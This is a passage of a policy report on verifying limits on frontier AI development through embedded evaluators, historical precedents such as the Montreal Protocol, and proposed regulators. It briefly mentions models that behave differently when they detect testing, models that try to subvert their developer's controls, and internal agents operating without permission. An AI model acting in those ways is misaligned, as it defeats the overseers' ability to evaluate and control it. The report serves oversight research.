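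DuPont changed its position in two steps. In 1986 it supported an international limit on CFCs, and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. On 4 March 1988 its chairman still told US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Eleven days later a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over populated areas. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

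The evidence clearly influenced DuPont, but so did its commercial interests. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales. American regulators were under pressure to act alone, which would have hurt DuPont and spared its European competitors, so a worldwide limit was better for the company. DuPont was also well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes, so by 1988 it could give up CFCs without leaving the business.

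Governments had signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It was itself conditional, taking effect only after at least 11 parties accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The first version required a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s. As substitutes arrived, governments tightened this to a complete phase-out, which rich countries had to finish by 1996.

They also agreed to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop importing products that contained them. A country that stayed out would therefore lose export markets instead of taking over the business that others had given up. Barrett (2003), in *Environment and Statecraft*, argues that this threat meant that once enough countries had joined, the rest did better by joining too. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. Every country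 eventually ratified the treaty.

Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements from South Korea and Japan helped scientists trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted.

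### What separated success from failure

The clearest difference is that the two successful schemes were backed by penalties from outside. A nuclear operator could lose its insurance or its licence, and a country outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade, while members of Responsible Care lost nothing by ignoring the codes. Both successful schemes also relied on people who could discover a breach without the company's cooperation. INPO's inspectors walked around the plant, and measuring stations could detect CFCs that had drifted from other countries.

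The cost of a limit may explain as much as enforcement does about whether companies observed it. Nuclear operators already wanted fewer shutdowns, because an idle plant earns nothing, and DuPont had other products to sell. Three cases cannot show which factor mattered most, and the industries differed in many other ways, but none shows companies voluntarily observing a limit that threatened their main source of growth.

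AI developers share the kind of danger that brought the nuclear industry together, since a catastrophe at one company could lead governments to shut down the rest. They can keep selling existing models during a slowdown, but they have no harmless substitute for a more powerful model. Outsiders also cannot check compliance by sampling the atmosphere. A training run leaves some traces, such as electricity use and chip purchases, but these do not show what the computers are working on, so someone has to check on site.

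### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September Amodei promised outside assessors, whom he calls embedded evaluators, the same kind of access as employees. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss whatever a company does with a model internally, and a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. A limit on research would apply mostly before release, so tests of finished models would be almost useless for checking compliance.

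Six METR employees have had access to internal tools at Anthropic's offices since October 2026, using company-supplied equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require some redactions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything itself because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

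METR had already begun the study behind its November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how it worked. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. The resulting estimate is much less precise than the headline suggests:

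- METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times.
- Test scores alone gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- An analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4 times.

For a trigger such as a doubling of progress, the drafters must therefore specify the analysis as well as the measure, and say which end of the analysis's range counts. Requiring the low end to reach the trigger protects developers from false alarms but starts the limit late. Requiring only the high end to reach it starts the limit earlier but makes false alarms more likely.

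Inside access also allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR based this judgement partly on a private version of the risk report and other data that outsiders never see.

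METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic's redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The redactions are frustrating for scientists who want to check the estimate of acceleration, but they matter less for a shared limit, because rivals only need to know whether Anthropic is keeping to it. An evaluator can confirm this without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

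They do have to trust the evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic about the warning threshold, which is some evidence of independence, but this does not show what would happen if METR reported a breach that cost the company billions.

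METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts access to the models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to embed evaluators, though it also said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, and acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report. The nuclear insurer suggests a funding model in which every signatory could pay into a common pool according to its computing power, and the pool would hire the evaluators for all of them.

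### Narrower access at OpenAI

Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would have employee-like access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but their access is much more limited. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI pilots.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
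|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risk assessments, including the speed of AI research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Main limit on access | Anthropic grants it voluntarily | OpenAI approves in advance which employees they can freely talk to | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
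| Main limit on publishing | Anthropic can require redactions | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to use what employees say | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo can explain publicly what it was unable to examine. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Those protections are valuable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's and that it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

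Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that there are no standards for such work yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

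The restriction on internal models is the most serious one for a shared limit. A company could use an unreleased model for months to speed up its research, which a waiting period is meant to prevent. If Transluce discovered OpenAI doing this, it could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public or OpenAI's rivals. A joint agreement would have to override such terms, at least enough to let evaluators report whether a company had complied.

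Even evaluators with employee-like access would miss some breaches. They can compare computing records with researchers' accounts of their work, but might never hear of computers rented through a subsidiary or research moved to a partner company. Employees who know about such arrangements could reveal them, so evaluators need a confidential way to hear from anyone on the staff, not only those the company has approved.

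A shared limit also requires evaluators to ask every company the same questions. The nearest example so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating without permission, not whether a company was keeping to a limit. But it shows that four rivals were willing to let one organisation assess them over the same period.

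### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed turning some of these voluntary arrangements into law. It listed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.

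The most important change from his June proposal is that the government could block a model's training and internal use, as well as its release, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. This power appears in the November text quoted by Lifland and would cover the stage at which AI helps to build its successor. Lifland supports the power but expects disputes over almost every decision because the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

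Compliance with the proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be easier to check, since a regulator would only need to see in the company's logs when a model finished training and when researchers began using it. But the rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by replacing one large improvement with a series of small ones. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the automation of AI research by two months, but he assumes, generously by his own account, that it applies to every improvement, however small. The delay to the automation of nearly all office work would be longer, at about three and a half to five months, but he still considers that far too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore an agreement with China.

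Amodei also wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points, which weaken the charge that Anthropic wants a single, friendly federal rule to protect itself. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. A bill could still meet resistance from the White House.

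### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would postpone the work further if necessary, and that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading.

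Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put the usual lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days is for the delay to dangerous capabilities, so Anthropic could fall several weeks behind a rival on its next big model without slowing its research much. Lifland thinks his group's figure is slightly too low.

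The estimate covers only the delayed run. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work that advances the frontier to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If they stay there, the move could slow Anthropic's research more than the delay does.

Anthropic had said in June that pausing alone would mostly change who is in front, so its decision to accept even a small delay alone has some value as a signal. But rivals cannot see from outside whether a training run has started. METR's staff at Anthropic can check, and a public statement from them in January would make the signal much stronger. The delay was also unconditional, so it gave competitors no particular reason to follow. With legal clearance, Anthropic could have offered to extend it by another six weeks if two named rivals stopped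 for the same period.

### Three models for a regulator

Someone has to receive the evaluators' reports and act on them. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each proposed a different kind of body, as Axios reported in the summer.

| Model | Power over developers | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation-style agency (Amodei) | Blocks dangerous models from the start | Failed tests and unreported incidents at any company under its law | Foreign developers, and research on models below its threshold |
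| Supervised industry body (Hassabis) | Begins with voluntary reviews, which could become a condition of selling a model | Differences between companies that take the same tests | Companies that stay out, and models that nobody plans to release |
| International agency (Altman) | Certifies countries and companies, and restricts access to models and markets for those that fail | Breaches at declared sites in member countries | Secret data centres, and states that refuse to join |

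**The aviation model** is the strictest. The tests in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Either a government agency or licensed private firms could carry them out. The private option would be quicker to set up but risky. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the safety approval to Boeing's own employees. Licensed AI evaluators should therefore answer to the government agency, which should decide which firm inspects which developer.

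**The industry body** could start soonest because it would begin with voluntary reviews. At that stage it would look a lot like Responsible Care, and the companies' current plan does not include the federal oversight that Hassabis proposed. FINRA, on which it is modelled, also shows the danger of a narrow remit. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years, but he ran his fraud through an investment advice business outside their authority. A body that reviews AI models before release could similarly miss a more powerful one that a company keeps for its own researchers.

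**The international agency** is the only one of the three designed for a developer in a country that has not imposed a limit. Altman would use access to American models and markets as leverage, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade. That could work on a country that depends on American AI, but it would work less well on China, which has its own. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency, on which he based the idea, mostly inspected sites that governments had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It gained wider powers only afterwards.

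An industry body could write the tests while an agency with legal powers enforced them, and an international agency could later compare results across countries. If a government can set up only one of these bodies, the consultation should recommend the agency with legal powers, because both INPO and the Montreal Protocol depended on governments that could punish those who stayed out.

### How to judge the result after a year

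A consultation with a mandate to advise can succeed even if no limit exists a year later, since governments may need longer to act. But the convener should publish its measures of success before the first meeting, so that nobody can choose them afterwards to fit the result. An outsider could check these:

| Question | Evidence | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone respond? | Published replies | Every developer and at least one government has answered each recommendation |
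| Has the limit gained enough support? | Signed commitments where they are lawful, or a bill or regulation | Signatories hold 80% of computing, or a government has formally proposed the limit |
| Can anyone check it? | Evaluators' terms, and lists of requests that companies refused | The same evaluator has asked every frontier developer the same questions and published the results |
| Has it cost anyone anything? | A plan dated before the talks, and an evaluator's confirmation | At least one company has delayed work that it would otherwise have done |
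| Has the text survived? | All published versions | No developer has weakened its own obligations alone |
| Would the critics come back? | A short survey, with results by group | Most members of every group would take part again |

The number of companies that endorse the final text is not on the list. Responsible Care had plenty of members.

The question about cost is the hardest to answer fairly, because a company may slow down for reasons unrelated to the talks, such as a shortage of chips. King and Lenox handled a similar problem by comparing members with non-members over the same period. An evaluator could do this on a small scale by measuring how quickly each developer's models improved in the year before the consultation and the year after. If signatories slowed and the others did not, the limit probably had some effect. With only five or six companies, this would be weak evidence,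 but better than relying on the companies' own announcements. The evaluator would need to collect the first set of figures before the talks begin.

It's also possible that nothing has triggered the limit, so nobody has had to slow down. In that case, the signatories could hold a drill. For one week, each developer would apply the 30% cap to its capabilities research while evaluators inspected its computing records. A week's delay would do little harm, and engineers would find out which systems they can't easily turn down. If the evaluators couldn't tell from the records who had kept to the cap, the signatories would need better records before relying on the cap in an emergency.
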